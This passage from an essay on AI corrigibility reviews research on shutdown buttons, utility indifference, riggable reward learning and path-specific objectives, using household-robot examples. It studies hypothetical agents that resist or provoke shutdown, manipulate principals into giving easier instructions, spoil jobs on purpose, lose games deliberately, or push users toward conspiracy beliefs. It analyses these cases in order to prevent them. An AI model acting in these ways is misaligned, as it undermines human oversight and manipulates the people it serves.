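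Everitt and Hutter call a system weakly corrigible if it has no incentive to prevent the user from updating its objective. They call it strongly corrigible if it also has an incentive to maintain the user's ability to make updates, for example by repairing a broken communication channel, and to avoid hard-to-reverse changes that the user might later object to. TI-ignoring agents are weakly corrigible but may not be strongly corrigible.

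Their example is an agent that is rewarded for the number of diamonds produced and can start a diamond-making process that is very hard to stop. It correctly predicts that the user wants only a million diamonds, but starts the process anyway. After a million diamonds, the user changes the reward function and the agent accepts the change, but by then neither can stop the process.

A household robot could do the same on a smaller scale. Suppose the householder tells it to clean the oven, and the quickest method is a four-hour cycle that keeps the oven door locked. Even if the robot knows that the householder will ask for a cake an hour later, it starts the cycle, because its plan gives no weight to that request. When the householder asks for the cake, the robot accepts the request but cannot carry it out because the oven is still locked.

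An indifferent agent also has no reason to protect its instructions from accidents or strangers. If somebody shouts an order through the kitchen window in the householder's voice, a TI-ignoring robot gains nothing by checking who spoke. The designers would have to add that check separately, and the robot's objective would give it no reason to maintain it.

A designer can end up with a TI-considering or a TI-ignoring agent without having chosen it. In reinforcement learning, SARSA learns the value of an action from what the agent actually does next, whereas Q-learning learns it from the best available next action. Following earlier work by Laurent Orseau and Armstrong, Everitt and Hutter suggest that algorithms like SARSA may be naturally TI-considering and algorithms like Q-learning naturally TI-ignoring. They warn that a TI-ignoring agent might accidentally learn the TI-considering view,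 since it is the accurate one.

### What instructions do to the assumptions

Everitt and Hutter (2021) claim that TI-ignoring agents have no instrumental goal to influence their future reward functions, but the claim depends on those functions being private, uninformative and state-based. These assumptions are reasonable for a set of numbers inside a machine but much less so for a spoken instruction.

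A private reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. Everitt and Hutter mention exceptions from game theory, in which other players can read an agent's reward function and offer it better contracts if the function is suitable. Instructions are rarely private, because the person who gives one also acts on it. Suppose a robot's current job is to keep the kitchen warm, and the householder will open the windows to let out the fumes if they ask it to clean the oven next. The robot can then do better at its *current* job by discouraging the householder from asking for the oven to be cleaned, even if it ignores the change this request would make to its own objective. In a causal diagram, the instruction now has an arrow to the next state of the kitchen that does not pass through the robot.

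An agent can't learn anything from an uninformative reward function about the state of the world that would be useful for its later decisions. But a robot told to "mop up the milk in the hall" learns that there is milk in the hall. If its current job is to find out where the cat has knocked things over, it could gain by getting the householder to give it more instructions, since each one may contain a clue. This motive is fairly mild because the robot is seeking informative instructions rather than easy ones. For agents with changing predictive models, Everitt and Hutter add a rule that the agent should plan as if it won't treat later models as information. A designer could apply the same rule to instructions, but the robot would then ignore some useful clues when planning.

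The state-based assumption matters most here. It requires that reward under the present function depend on the state of the world and not on what the reward function later becomes. The instruction "Clean the oven" satisfies this assumption, but "Do whatever I ask this afternoon" violates it because the robot's success depends on what the householder asks for. Even a robot that pursues only this instruction, by its present standard, gains if the afternoon's requests are easy. The current-instruction objective has then turned back into the total-success objective without any change by the designers.

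Ordinary work often involves instructions that refer to others not yet given, such as "help Maria until five", "take over the front desk" and "finish the list, and I'll add to it as I go". A principal who gives a current-instruction agent a standing order like these also gives it a reason to influence the orders that follow.

### The shutdown button

Researchers first studied these opposite incentives in detail for the instruction to stop. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, consider an agent that acts once, sees whether its programmers have pressed a shutdown button, and then acts again. If they haven't pressed it, the agent's utility comes from its normal goal. If they have, it gets utility *c* for shutting down. The paper proves that the agent will give up some utility to prevent the press if *c* is too low, and to cause it if *c* is too high.

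For example, let normal operation be worth 10, and let the chance of a press be one half if the agent doesn't interfere. Interfering costs the agent 1 point of its normal value and can move the chance of a press down to 0.1 or up to 0.9. The three options are worth

- 5 + 0.5*c* if it does nothing
- 8.1 + 0.1*c* if it prevents a press
- 0.9 + 0.9*c* if it provokes one

Prevention is the best option if *c* is below 7.75, and provocation is best if *c* is above 10.25. Between these values, the agent leaves the button alone. The safe range shrinks as the agent loses less by interfering, and if it loses nothing, only *c* = 10 is safe.

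The current-instruction and total-success objectives correspond to different values of *c*. A TI-considering agent with a current-instruction objective values a new instruction by how well the old one will be carried out under it. Often the old one won't be carried out at all, so *c* is close to zero and the agent resists the change. A total-success agent values the new instruction by how well it can carry out that instruction. If stopping counts as a success, *c* is very high, because stopping is one of the easiest instructions to follow.

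Soares and colleagues point out that an agent that can't press its own button might do harm on purpose to get its programmers to press it. Similarly, a household robot might scratch the oven door each time it cleans the oven, so that the householder sooner or later stops asking. The robot hasn't lied or argued for cleaning the counter instead, and its behaviour looks like clumsiness. It has this motive only if it plans over a long horizon, since it loses points on every job it spoils.

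Goldstein (2024) argues in *Shutdown seeking AI* that manipulation by agents that want to be shut down is not such a serious problem, because an agent with access to its own off-button will push it and has no need to manipulate anybody. This works because a machine that switches itself off has done no damage and has shown its designers that something is wrong. It doesn't help much with other easy instructions. If a robot told to clean the oven had a button that changed its instruction to cleaning the counter, it would push the button every time and leave the oven dirty.

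#### Compensating the agent for a change

One could set *c* to the right value automatically. In the utility indifference method, which Soares and colleagues take from Armstrong, the agent gets an adjustment whenever the button is pressed. For each first action *a*, the adjustment is

f(a) = E[U_N | not pressed, a] − E[U_S | pressed, a]

where U_N is the normal utility function and U_S is the one for shutting down. It adds what the agent would have expected without a press and subtracts what it expects from shutting down, so both cases are worth the same. Applied to instructions, this would pay a robot for its lost prospects whenever the householder changed the job, and the robot would then gain nothing by the change itself.

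Soares and colleagues prove that this agent will shut down when told and has no incentive to change the chance that its shutdown button is pressed. They also find that it has no incentive to preserve its ability to shut down. If it writes software for heavy machinery, for example, it won't make any effort to ensure that the machinery responds to the button. Everitt and Hutter find the same neglect in TI-ignoring agents.

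The method also brings back a form of inducement. In the 2015 example, a coin toss is worth 10 to the agent if it lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If the agent just watches the toss, its expected value is 5. But if it first builds an arm that presses the shutdown button on tails, the button stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so the expected value without a press becomes 10. The agent builds the arm because the adjustment then gives it 10 on tails too.

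Suppose instead that the robot has to clean an oven. The job is worth 10 if the oven is lightly soiled and nothing if it is hopelessly burnt, and the two are equally likely. The robot can arrange to knock over a vase whenever the oven turns out to be burnt, so that the householder tells it to sweep up the pieces. The oven job then continues only when the oven is easy to clean, so the robot expects 10 instead of 5. The method was meant to stop the robot from caring about its instructions, but it gives the robot a reason to get new ones whenever the current job turns out badly. Soares and colleagues think a different kind of counterfactual reasoning might fix this, but they leave the question open.

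#### Accepting an update without seeking one

Hudson shows both problems in a grid. To reach its target, an agent has to cross a tile that may trigger a shutdown request. A button elsewhere disables such requests. If the designers penalise refusing a request, the agent detours to the button. If they reward accepting one, it goes back over the tile to trigger more.

Hudson's solution first lets the agent refuse any update at no cost, so that the detour to the button is a waste of time. It then gives a new reward for each action,

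Q(action while refusing updates) + δ if the agent accepts updates

where Q is the total future value of the action under the original goal. The agent cares only about this immediate reward. It therefore goes straight to the target, as it would if it could refuse, and accepts any request because of the small bonus δ. It gains nothing by triggering a request, since it receives the bonus for being willing to accept, whether or not a request arrives.

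For instructions, the result depends on what the designers choose as the original goal. If each instruction is a goal, the agent acts as though its current instruction will last and gives it up when told to. But if the goal is to succeed at whatever instructions the principal issues, the instructions are part of the environment. The method keeps the actions that were best under the original goal, and one of these may be to persuade the principal to issue easier instructions. The resulting agent would let its designers replace its whole objective but would still try to get easier instructions.

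Hudson also notes that the method doesn't strictly discourage an agent from preventing an update if the agent loses nothing by doing so, and recommends making interference at least slightly disadvantageous. This is practical for a physical button but harder for a conversation, where a misleading answer takes no longer than an honest one.

#### From stopping to other instructions

*Human Control* deals with a single yes-or-no instruction to shut down, arguing that this case is probably key to the general one with many instructions. Its main definition requires three properties. The agent is obedient if it is certain to shut down when told to. It ensures vigilance if the human asks for shutdown whenever, given what they know, letting the agent continue would be worse than stopping it. It is cautious if shutting it down does no harm on average. The paper proves that an agent with all three properties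 has non-negative expected value for the human.

The proof allows the user to ask for shutdown too often. An agent that always got its user to switch it off could therefore satisfy the definition, even though it would have induced the easiest instruction. This is reasonable for a safety guarantee, because an agent that stops unnecessarily only fails to be useful.

Ordinary jobs have no similar safe direction. If a robot gets the householder to ask for a clean counter too often, the oven stays greasy, and if it gets them to ask for a clean oven too often, the oven wears out. Vigilance won't reveal the problem either, because the human only has to ask for shutdown when continuing is worse than stopping, and a robot that wipes a counter every day is better than no robot. We can therefore learn a good deal from the result about agents that resist instructions, but little about agents that seek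 easy ones.

### Valuing the next instruction

A TI-considering agent follows instructions but can still be hard to stop, because its current instruction gives it a reason to prevent a "stop" instruction from arriving. One proposed fix is to have the agent value the next hypothetical instruction above the current one. Each instruction would include a clause that puts accepting and following future instructions ahead of the task itself.

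Whether this brings back the motive to induce easy instructions depends on what "value" means. Suppose that the agent puts weight *w* on succeeding at the next instruction and 1 − *w* on succeeding at the present one. It can spend this step on its job, which succeeds with probability *h*, or on persuading the principal, which works with probability *q* and makes the next instruction succeed with probability *e* instead of *h*. Persuasion pays when

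w · q(e − h) > (1 − w) · h

With the usual success rates and a one-in-ten chance of persuasion, this happens once *w* is above about 0.77, so an agent that gave both instructions equal weight would keep working. But the rider is supposed to make the next instruction dominate, and as *w* approaches 1, even a very small chance of persuasion is worth taking.

The rider also makes the agent reluctant to shut down, because an agent that has been switched off receives no further instructions. This problem remains even if the agent's goals are ranked so that it first shuts down if told to, then stays open to new instructions, then does its present task. The agent satisfies the first goal equally well if nobody ever tells it to shut down, so that goal gives it no reason to let a shutdown order through, while the second goal gives it a reason to block one.

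#### Sweeter goals

The philosopher Simon Goldstein suggests a version of the repair that has the same weakness. In a draft on corrigible AI, he proposes that an agent choose by averaging its present utility function with the ones it may have later. In his example, an AI has made 500 paperclips, which it values at 1 unit each. It can make 500 more, or let people change its goal to staples, worth 10 units each, and make 500 of those. Keeping its goal is worth 1000 units. Changing it is worth 500 by the present goal and 5000 by the new one, which averages 2750, so the AI accepts the change.

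The agent accepts because the new goal gives generous credit. With equal weights, it would refuse any change that valued a staple at less than 3 units. People could therefore correct this agent only by offering it more credit for similar work. Goldstein calls goals with this extra credit "sweetened" and recognises that the agent would then have a reason to manipulate people into offering them. An easy instruction is sweetened in the same sense, since it yields more success for less work.

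He considers giving more generous future goals less weight. In the example, the agent becomes indifferent to the change if its present goal has a weight of about 0.89. The designers would have to know how generous each possible goal is, which for instructions means knowing how easy the agent would find every job. He also considers counting future goals only when the agent can reach them with little effort, so that elaborate persuasion would earn nothing. He concedes that this could leave a constant "low grade manipulation" through low-effort actions that slightly raise the chance of a better goal. The robot's passing remark about the oven is one such action.

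#### Trillions of instructions

One critic of instruction-following asks what would stop an instruction-following agent from trying to get trillions of easy instructions every second. The objection holds against any objective that counts fulfilled instructions. If each one earns a point, a trillion trivial instructions score a trillion times as much as cleaning the oven, so the agent could disobey a few real orders to get them and still come out ahead. Scoring the proportion fulfilled doesn't help, because a trillion successes would outweigh almost any number of failures.

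The flood of instructions is easy to prevent. In the grid, only the last instruction counts, so a thousand instructions in one step are worth no more than one, and the agent again has an incentive to get a single easy instruction that lasts. Defenders of instruction-following also say that designers can specify whose instructions count and exclude the agent. This stops the agent from giving itself instructions, but not from influencing the people whose instructions count.

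The current-instruction objective deals with the objection more directly, since such an agent places no value on fulfilling future instructions unless its present instruction mentions them. Its weak point is the period before anyone has given an instruction, when the agent has no standard for judging the future and whatever it treats as its first instruction will shape its plans. The same critic worries that the agent might start with "maximize this easy thing and ignore later instructions". A TI-considering agent would then have a reason to keep that instruction permanently.

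Another reply is to order the agent not to manipulate anyone, with a definition agreed beforehand. Soares and colleagues doubt that penalties for deception and manipulation solve the underlying problem, because the agent still has its original reason to change what people believe. The penalty therefore encourages it to look for ways of doing so that fall outside the definition. They would rather have a system that doesn't look for such ways at all, even if the search is likely to fail.

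#### Readiness instead of success

The word "hypothetical" in the proposal suggests a better reading. The agent could value being *ready* for whatever instruction might come, whichever one actually does. Its score would be

Σᵢ P₀(i) · P(success | i, state of the world)

where P₀ is a list of probabilities for the possible instructions that the designers fix in advance. This is the sum from Yudkowsky's argument with one change: the agent can no longer affect the left-hand factor.

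If P₀ gives "rocks" and "diamonds" equal chances, the agent with the usual success rates starts with a readiness of 0.625. Persuading the principal to say "rocks" leaves its readiness unchanged, but moving an obstacle so that it can get a diamond three times in four raises its readiness to 0.875. The agent now has a reason to prepare for hard instructions and no reason to avoid them. If the designers count a missed or impossible order as a failure, it also has a reason to keep the intercom working and not to start a four-hour oven cycle just before teatime.

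This closely resembles a method that *Human Control* calls causal indifference and credits to Jessica Taylor's 2016 work. The agent evaluates its plans as if something outside its control had set the instruction. *Human Control* reports that such agents prepare to follow corrective instructions without trying to influence them, and avoid building helpers that can't be shut down. Designers still have to choose P₀, and if they leave out an instruction that the principal later gives, the agent will have had no reason to prepare for it.

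The method also fails to give the agent a reason to keep the human properly informed. Although the household robot gains nothing by steering the householder towards the counter, it has no incentive to mention the grease in the oven either. To have a reason to mention it, the robot would need some stake in whether the householder gives the right instruction.

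## Agents that treat instructions as evidence of what the principal wants

A robot would have a stake in getting instructions that reflect the householder's wishes if its reward depended on those wishes and the instructions were only evidence of them. If it was unsure whether the householder minded grease in the oven, it would mention the grease to find out. It would gain nothing from an easy instruction that didn't reflect what the householder wants.

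In their 2021 version, Everitt and Hutter call this approach uninfluenceable learning, meaning that the agent's actions don't change the expected result of the process by which it learns its objective. In one design, direct learning, the agent infers what the principal wants from what they say. The other uses a counterfactual reward function, where the agent works out what the principal would have said if the agent had behaved in some fixed, harmless way.

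### Learning what the principal wants

A direct learning agent tries to maximize the intended reward function, which it can't see. It starts with a prior, meaning a probability for each thing the principal might want. It also has a likelihood, which gives the probability of each thing the principal might say, depending on what they want and on the situation in which they speak. When the principal says *d* in situation *s*, the agent revises its belief in each possible wish θ by Bayes' rule:

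P(θ | d, s) ∝ P(d | θ, s) · P(θ)

It then picks the plan with the highest expected reward, averaged over the wishes it still thinks possible.

The formula includes the situation because the agent helps to create it. In the example of the expert and the fool, the agent starts out believing that the user is equally likely to want diamonds or rocks. The expert always tells the truth, so the answer "diamonds" makes the agent certain that the user wants diamonds. The fool says "rock" whatever the user wants, so the fool's answer doesn't change the agent's belief. Trying for a diamond twice is still worth 0.5 points. Visiting the fool and then picking up a rock is now worth 0, whereas the standard agent valued it at 1.

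The same holds when a single principal gives the instructions and the agent can always persuade them to say "rocks". A principal who wants diamonds and one who wants rocks then both say "rocks", so the instruction gives no information about which one they want. Obeying is worth 0.5 and inducing is worth 0.

An agent that pursues its current instruction gives the same two figures, but the two agents differ if the principal changes their mind unprompted. The direct learner treats an unprompted "rocks" as information about its own objective and can prepare for it in advance. For example, a robot that learns this way and knows the householder is likely to want a cake at teatime would not start a four-hour oven cycle at three o'clock. It would also repair a broken intercom so that it could hear from the householder.

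### Why the agent can't plan to change its own mind

If persuasion sometimes fails, the principal's answer can change the agent's belief about what the principal wants. Suppose the agent is 90 per cent sure that the principal wants diamonds, and it asks, "Wouldn't you prefer rocks?" A principal who wants diamonds says "rocks" one time in ten, and one who wants rocks always says "rocks". The agent expects to hear "rocks" with probability 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.19, which would lower its belief in diamonds to about 0.47. It expects to hear "diamonds" with probability 0.81, which would raise that belief to 1. Its average belief after the answer is 0.19 × 0.47 + 0.81 × 1 ≈ 0.9, the same as before it asked.

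This happens with any question. For an action *a* and every reply *d* that the principal might give,

Σ_d P(d | a) · P(θ | d, a) = Σ_d P(θ, d | a) = P(θ | a) = P(θ)

The last step holds because the agent's action can't change what the principal already wants. A direct learner therefore obeys Armstrong's conservation of expected ethics automatically. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, compare this to looking for milk in the fridge. Deciding to open the fridge shouldn't change how likely you think it is to contain milk, but seeing the milk should.

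Their 2016 paper turns the principle into a restriction on an agent that learns what people value from the rewards they give it. The agent predicts its next reward in two ways, from its experience of how the world behaves and from its beliefs about what people value. It may take only actions after which the two predictions agree. If it jams its sensor so that the reward always reads 1, the first prediction is 1 with near certainty, but an agent that is unsure what people value gives 1 a much lower probability in the second. The restriction therefore forbids jamming the sensor. It would also forbid the leading question above, because the chance of hearing "rocks" is 0.19 but the chance that the principal wants them is 0.1. The proof covers an agent that acts once and receives one reward.

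They prove that, without the restriction, this agent values its actions exactly as an ordinary reward maximizer does. After receiving reward *r* in a state, it keeps only the value systems that assign *r* to that state, so the value it expects a state to have always equals the reward it expects to receive there. Treating a signal as evidence therefore protects against tampering only if the agent takes account of how the signal was produced.

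### What instructions do to the guarantee

Everitt and Hutter claim that a direct learning agent's only instrumental goal for its principal's words is to make them more informative about the intended reward function. The claim depends on three assumptions from current-RF optimization, applied to the principal's words. The words must be private, meaning that they affect the world only through the agent's actions. They must carry no information about anything except the principal's wishes. The reward must depend on those wishes and the state of the world, not on the words themselves. Under these assumptions, the words can affect reward only through the agent's later actions.

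If success means fulfilling the instruction, the reward depends by definition on the instruction's wording, and the agent again maximizes total success. To keep the guarantee, designers have to define success as giving the principal what they want, whether or not they asked for it.

Giving an instruction can create the preference it expresses. A householder who says "put the blue cups on the left" may have had no view about the cups until then, and the left is now the right place because they said so. Some people also value being obeyed for its own sake. Suppose a share λ of what the principal values is that the agent fetches the object they last named, and the rest is that it fetches the object they wanted all along. With *n* steps left, obeying "diamonds" is worth 0.25*n*. Spending one step persuading the principal to ask for rocks, then fetching rocks, is worth λ(*n* − 1) if the persuasion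 always works. If λ is one half, persuasion is better with three or more steps left, and if λ is a quarter or less, it is never better. So an agent that understands its principal perfectly can still gain by inducing easier instructions if the principal cares enough about obedience.

Instructions aren't private either, because the householder and anyone else who hears a request may act on it. Suppose the householder wants the whole kitchen clean, and their daughter cleans the oven whenever the robot is asked to clean the counter. Even if the robot treats the request purely as evidence, it gains by getting the householder to ask for the counter, because the daughter will then clean the oven.

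Instructions are also informative. An order to clean the oven suggests that the householder hates grease, and a householder who hates grease will wipe the hob without being asked, so the robot also learns something about the future state of the hob. As with the milk in the hall, this gives the robot only the milder motive to seek revealing instructions.

### Doubting, questioning and misreading the principal

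An agent that treats instructions as evidence, such as a direct learner, can judge an instruction uninformative and not learn from it, which the person who gave the instruction will see as disobedience. Everitt and Hutter say this is no problem when the instruction really is mistaken, citing *Should robots be obedient?* (2017) by Smitha Milli and colleagues. They cite Ryan Carey's 2018 work for the danger that the agent misjudges the instruction because the agent's likelihood function is wrong.

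The agent can disobey even if it thinks its principal is usually right. Suppose it starts out thinking the principal is equally likely to want a diamond or a rock, and believes that people ask for what they want 75 per cent of the time. Its attempts succeed 25 per cent of the time for diamonds and always for rocks. After hearing "diamonds", it values trying for a diamond at 0.75 × 0.25 ≈ 0.19 and a rock at 0.25 × 1 = 0.25, so it fetches a rock. With these success rates, it obeys a request for diamonds only if it believes that instructions are more than 80 per cent reliable. The direct learner has no motive to seek an easier instruction, but it may do the easier job without being told to.

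The agent's search for information can also become a nuisance. Suppose it is 90 per cent sure of diamonds and could use one step to extract a definitive answer. If it works without asking, it expects 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.225 points a step. If it asks first, it expects 0.9 × 0.25 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.325 points for each step after that. It therefore gains by asking first whenever four or more steps remain. Everitt and Hutter give the example of an agent that forcefully interrogates its user. The agent would have to believe that people tell the truth under pressure, but the guarantee doesn't rule out that belief.

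#### When the agent has the wrong likelihood

The most serious problem arises when the agent misjudges how likely the principal is to give each instruction. Suppose the agent believes instructions are 90 per cent reliable, whatever prompts them. It hears "diamonds" and becomes 90 per cent sure that the principal wants diamonds. Then it makes an idle remark about rocks, and the principal, who is easily led, says "rocks". An agent that knew the principal was easily led would stay at 90 per cent. This agent multiplies its odds of 9 to 1 by a likelihood ratio of 1 to 9 and returns to 50 per cent. It now values a rock at 0.5 and an attempt at a diamond at 0.125, so it collects rocks.

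The agent had no motive to bring this about. Before making the remark, it expected to hear "rocks" with probability 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18, and it expected its belief to stay at 0.9 on average. The principal still ended up with an agent that fetches the easy object after a conversation the agent started.

The agent lacks a motive to induce easy instructions only because it uses the same faulty likelihood to predict replies and to learn from them. Suppose it instead uses a separate, more accurate model, which predicts that the remark will certainly produce "rocks", but still takes the word at face value when updating its beliefs. With two steps left, obeying is worth 2 × 0.225 = 0.45, while making the remark and then fetching a rock is worth 0.5, so the agent again has a motive to induce the instruction. A language model that predicts people well but interprets their orders by a crude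 rule would be in this position.

Designers can't fix the likelihood by training it on results within the model, because the agent never observes the principal's wishes or the rewards that follow from them. One proposal assumes that people act more or less rationally to get what they want, but that assumption doesn't hold for someone the agent has misled or drugged. In their 2019 version, Everitt and Hutter suggest making the agent indifferent to changes in its likelihood, so that people can correct it. They warn that without this indifference, the agent may not be even weakly corrigible.

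#### Evidence the agent can't check

An agent that reasons carefully can also fail for lack of data. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) compares an agent that maximizes observed reward with one that uses observed reward only as evidence of true reward. To make the problem easier, the paper assumes that neither agent can get stuck, most states are fairly rewarding, and only a limited number of states give false readings. It still proves that there are sets of such worlds in which both agents lose almost as much as possible. With eight states and rewards between 0 and 1, each agent can fall short of the best policy by 0.875 per step in the worst case.

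If an agent learns the reward of a state only by being in it, nothing contradicts a falsely high reward observed there. A robot that learns what the householder wants only through conversations it takes part in has a similar problem. Everitt and colleagues recommend giving the agent feedback about situations other than its current one, such as by letting it watch a person act, learn from stories, or receive an occasional careful evaluation. The robot might use a list of chores the householder wrote before buying it, or watch which parts of the kitchen they clean themselves.

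### What the principal would have said

The counterfactual reward function avoids the need to model the principal's wishes. Applied to instructions, it works as follows:

1. The designers choose a fixed policy, π_safe, that they trust to have little influence on the principal.
2. The agent predicts the states S_k that its own plan would bring about.
3. Using everything it has observed so far, it predicts the instructions Ĩ_k that the principal would have given if it had followed π_safe.
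4. It picks the plan with the highest expected value of Σ R(S_k, Ĩ_k).

In the running example, π_safe never visits the fool, so the hypothetical instruction is "diamonds". Asking the fool and fetching a rock is again worth 0, and trying for diamonds is worth 0.5. The real instruction matters only as evidence of the hypothetical one, so Everitt and Hutter conclude that the agent's only motive for influencing the real instruction is to make it better evidence.

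This design suits instruction-following better than direct learning does in one respect. It can define success as fulfilling an instruction, because the agent can't affect the instruction that determines the reward. The agent does need to know how its principal behaves, and the principal's behaviour has to follow the same causal rules in the real and the hypothetical world. The agent can learn those rules from observation, unlike a person's hidden wishes.

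The drawback is that the agent may ignore an instruction the principal actually gives if they wouldn't have given it under π_safe. Many ordinary instructions respond to what the agent is doing, and the design is weakest on those that correct the agent's own mistakes. Suppose the robot scours a non-stick pan with steel wool and the householder shouts, "Stop scrubbing!" If π_safe keeps the robot in its cupboard, the householder would not have given that order under π_safe, so the robot's objective gives it no weight.

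### Learning that an agent can rig

In *Pitfalls of Learning a Reward Function Online* (2020), Armstrong, Leike and colleagues distinguished two properties of reward-learning processes. A process is unriggable if the reward function the agent learns is, on average, the same whatever policy it chooses. It is uninfluenceable if the reward function depends only on facts about the environment that the agent discovers and can't alter. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. Everitt and Hutter introduce uninfluenceable learning with a phrase about a constant expected result, which describes only unriggability, although both of their designs are uninfluenceable.

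Armstrong and colleagues illustrate the difference with a child who will take up whichever career the first parent it asks recommends. Being a banker earns 10 and being a doctor earns 1.

| What the parents would answer | Type of learning | What choosing a parent does |
|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor", for certain | Riggable | Settles the career |
| All four combinations equally likely | Unriggable but influenceable | Can change the answer, but not in a predictable direction |
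| Both the same, with either career equally likely | Uninfluenceable | Nothing, since either parent reveals the same fact |

In the middle case, each parent says "banker" half the time, so the child can't make that answer more likely by choosing whom to ask. But if the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child's proper career depends on whom it asks, so no fact about the world determines it.

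Here too, an agent can steer its reward function without changing the average, as in Armstrong's 2015 example of cake and death. In another example from the 2020 paper, a coin decides whether an agent plays chess as white or black, and the agent gets a reward if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the two reward functions without swapping the sides, so that it is rewarded when its opponent wins. Each reward function still has a one-half chance, so the process is unriggable. The agent swaps them because deliberately losing at chess is much easier than winning.

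#### Pointless questions and questions left unasked

Armstrong and colleagues also ran the parents example in a small grid, with 1,000 Q-learning training runs for each set-up. The agent starts between a pile of money and a stethoscope, with the father one square away and the mother two. It loses 0.1 reward each turn. The researchers compared a standard learner with a counterfactual one. Under the counterfactual learner's π_safe, the agent goes to the mother, which makes what she says the correct standard.

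When the mother was sure to say "banker" and the father "doctor", the counterfactual agent went straight to the money and earned 9.9. The standard agent walked to the mother first and earned 9.5. It already knew what she would say, but it got full credit for banking only after hearing her say it. An instruction-follower with this flaw would get people to tell it to do things it already knows they want.

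When both parents were sure to say "doctor", the standard agent asked neither, for the same reason that Armstrong's earlier agent avoided asking about cake. It took the money at half value, for a nominal reward of 4.9. Judged by the career both parents would have recommended, it earned −0.1, compared with 0.9 for the counterfactual agent. When all four combinations of the parents' answers were equally likely, the standard agent asked the father because he was nearer. Its nominal reward was 5.2, but by the mother's standard it earned 2.45, compared with 5.0 for the counterfactual agent.

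These results come from a twelve-square grid in which the designers decided whose statements were correct. They show what the objectives reward, but provide little evidence of how often a larger system would find such strategies.

#### How far the labels can be trusted

The paper also proves that, if one allows a large enough set of possible worlds, any unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart with the same expected reward functions, so agents using the two processes would behave identically. In the parents example, the counterpart assigns worlds where both parents say "banker" a reward function equal to one and a half times the banker's minus half the doctor's, which nobody would propose as the right ambition for a child. By the same theorem, the chess agent that loses on purpose also has an uninfluenceable counterpart. Uninfluenceability is therefore reassuring only if designers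 believe in the possible worlds and a person might plausibly hold the reward functions.

Armstrong and colleagues use the example of a message in an envelope. The instruction "Maximize the reward function written in this envelope an hour ago" is uninfluenceable. The instruction "Maximize the one that will be in it in an hour" is riggable, because the agent can write the message. The instruction "Maximize the one that would have been in it in an hour if we had not turned you on" is also uninfluenceable, because the agent can still write its own message but learns nothing from doing so about the one it has to follow.

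Ordinary instructions resemble the second envelope. The paper concedes that a learning process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. To make one uninfluenceable, designers would have to settle a great deal beforehand, including precisely what "asking a parent" means. But people give instructions largely because they haven't settled everything beforehand.

Everitt and Hutter propose a compromise in which the agent learns in an uninfluenceable way but ignores the possibility that people will change how it learns. If the learning goes wrong, the user can replace the learning rule with one that always returns the current reward function. The agent has no reason to resist this change, and afterwards it works like agents that pursue their current instruction.

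### Leaving the principal's mind out of the calculation

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, argue that an agent should leave alone the "delicate" parts of the state, which are hard to write a reward for and where deliberate action can easily do harm. A person's political beliefs are one example. Designers may also want to avoid writing a reward in order to keep roles separate, as when judges apply the law without weighing its political effects. A principal's choice of instruction fits the definition of delicate well.

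The agent then maximizes only the effects of its actions that don't pass through the delicate state. The designers pick a default action and estimate how the delicate state would develop under it. They score each plan as if the delicate state had developed that way, while letting the plan affect everything else.

In their toy example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path gives a reward of 1. The short path would give 10, but a person is standing on it. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short path. An agent that treats the person's position as delicate evaluates every plan as though the person were still on the path, so pushing them gains nothing and it takes the long path. If the person falls into the river for some other reason, this agent takes the short path.

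Several earlier remedies amount to choosing a default for the delicate state. Holding the state at its present value gives the objective of an agent that pursues its current instruction, and estimating how the state would develop under a trusted policy gives the counterfactual reward function. In the general version, this estimate is made again at each step from the actual present, so the householder's "Stop scrubbing!" would count from the moment they said it, even though a robot in a cupboard would never have heard it.

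The agent also accepts the results of its own accidents. When Farquhar and colleagues made the ice-cream agent act at random one time in ten, it sometimes pushed the person in by mistake and then took the short path. Its average reward was 1.43 instead of 1, but fell to 0.9 when they subtracted 11 points for each push. Similarly, a robot that accidentally talked the householder into asking for the counter would then wipe it.

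#### Influence without a motive

Removing an agent's motive to influence a delicate state makes the agent safe only if that state is stable, meaning that actions not intended to influence it are unlikely to harm it. Farquhar and colleagues tested this in a simulated recommender system with ten types of user and ten types of article, in which users grow fonder of whatever they see. Their objective slowed the drift in users' preferences without making the recommendations meaningfully less accurate, but it didn't stop the drift. Even random recommendations caused some. Accurate recommendations repeatedly show people the same topics, and in this simulation that alone shifts their tastes.

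Instructions may be unstable in the same way. Someone whose robot always gets the counter spotless but usually leaves the oven streaky will probably learn to ask for the counter. This can happen without the robot saying anything, and no change to its objective would prevent it, because the person is drawing a sensible conclusion from the robot's honest work.

The method also has practical limits. Beyond a single step, experiments alone generally can't identify the path-specific effects, so designers need a simulator or further assumptions. They also have to decide what counts as delicate. If they include everything in the householder's mind, the robot loses its motive to lie about the oven, but also its motive to report truthfully that the oven is clean.

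### Whose wishes count when wishes change

The diagram for direct learning has no arrow into the principal's wishes. Everitt and Hutter treat those wishes as fixed, and the argument that an agent can't plan to move its own beliefs relies on this. If the robot can make the householder genuinely like grime, it can change what it is trying to learn.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) extends the Markov decision process to cover such cases. Each state of the person's mind θ, which includes their preferences, beliefs and emotions, has its own reward function R_θ. The agent's actions can change θ. A problem is "normatively ambiguous" if no policy is best according to all the reward functions the person might come to have.

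In their main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob at first rates seeing them at −100, but once he believes them, he rates seeing more at +100. A system that scores each step by Bob's rating at the time loses 100 once and gains 100 at every later step, so it turns him into a conspiracy theorist whenever it has more than two steps. This objective has the same form as total success, with Bob's state of mind in place of the instruction.

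An alternative is to score everything by Bob's initial view, as the current-instruction objective scores everything by the instruction now in force. If the system first interacts with Bob before he has heard any conspiracy theories, it then leaves him alone, but if it first interacts with him afterwards, it feeds him conspiracy theories forever, even if he would otherwise have lost interest. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. They also imagine a therapy chatbot that learns a user's preferences while he endorses unhealthy patterns of thought, and keeps encouraging those patterns after he might have begun to question them.

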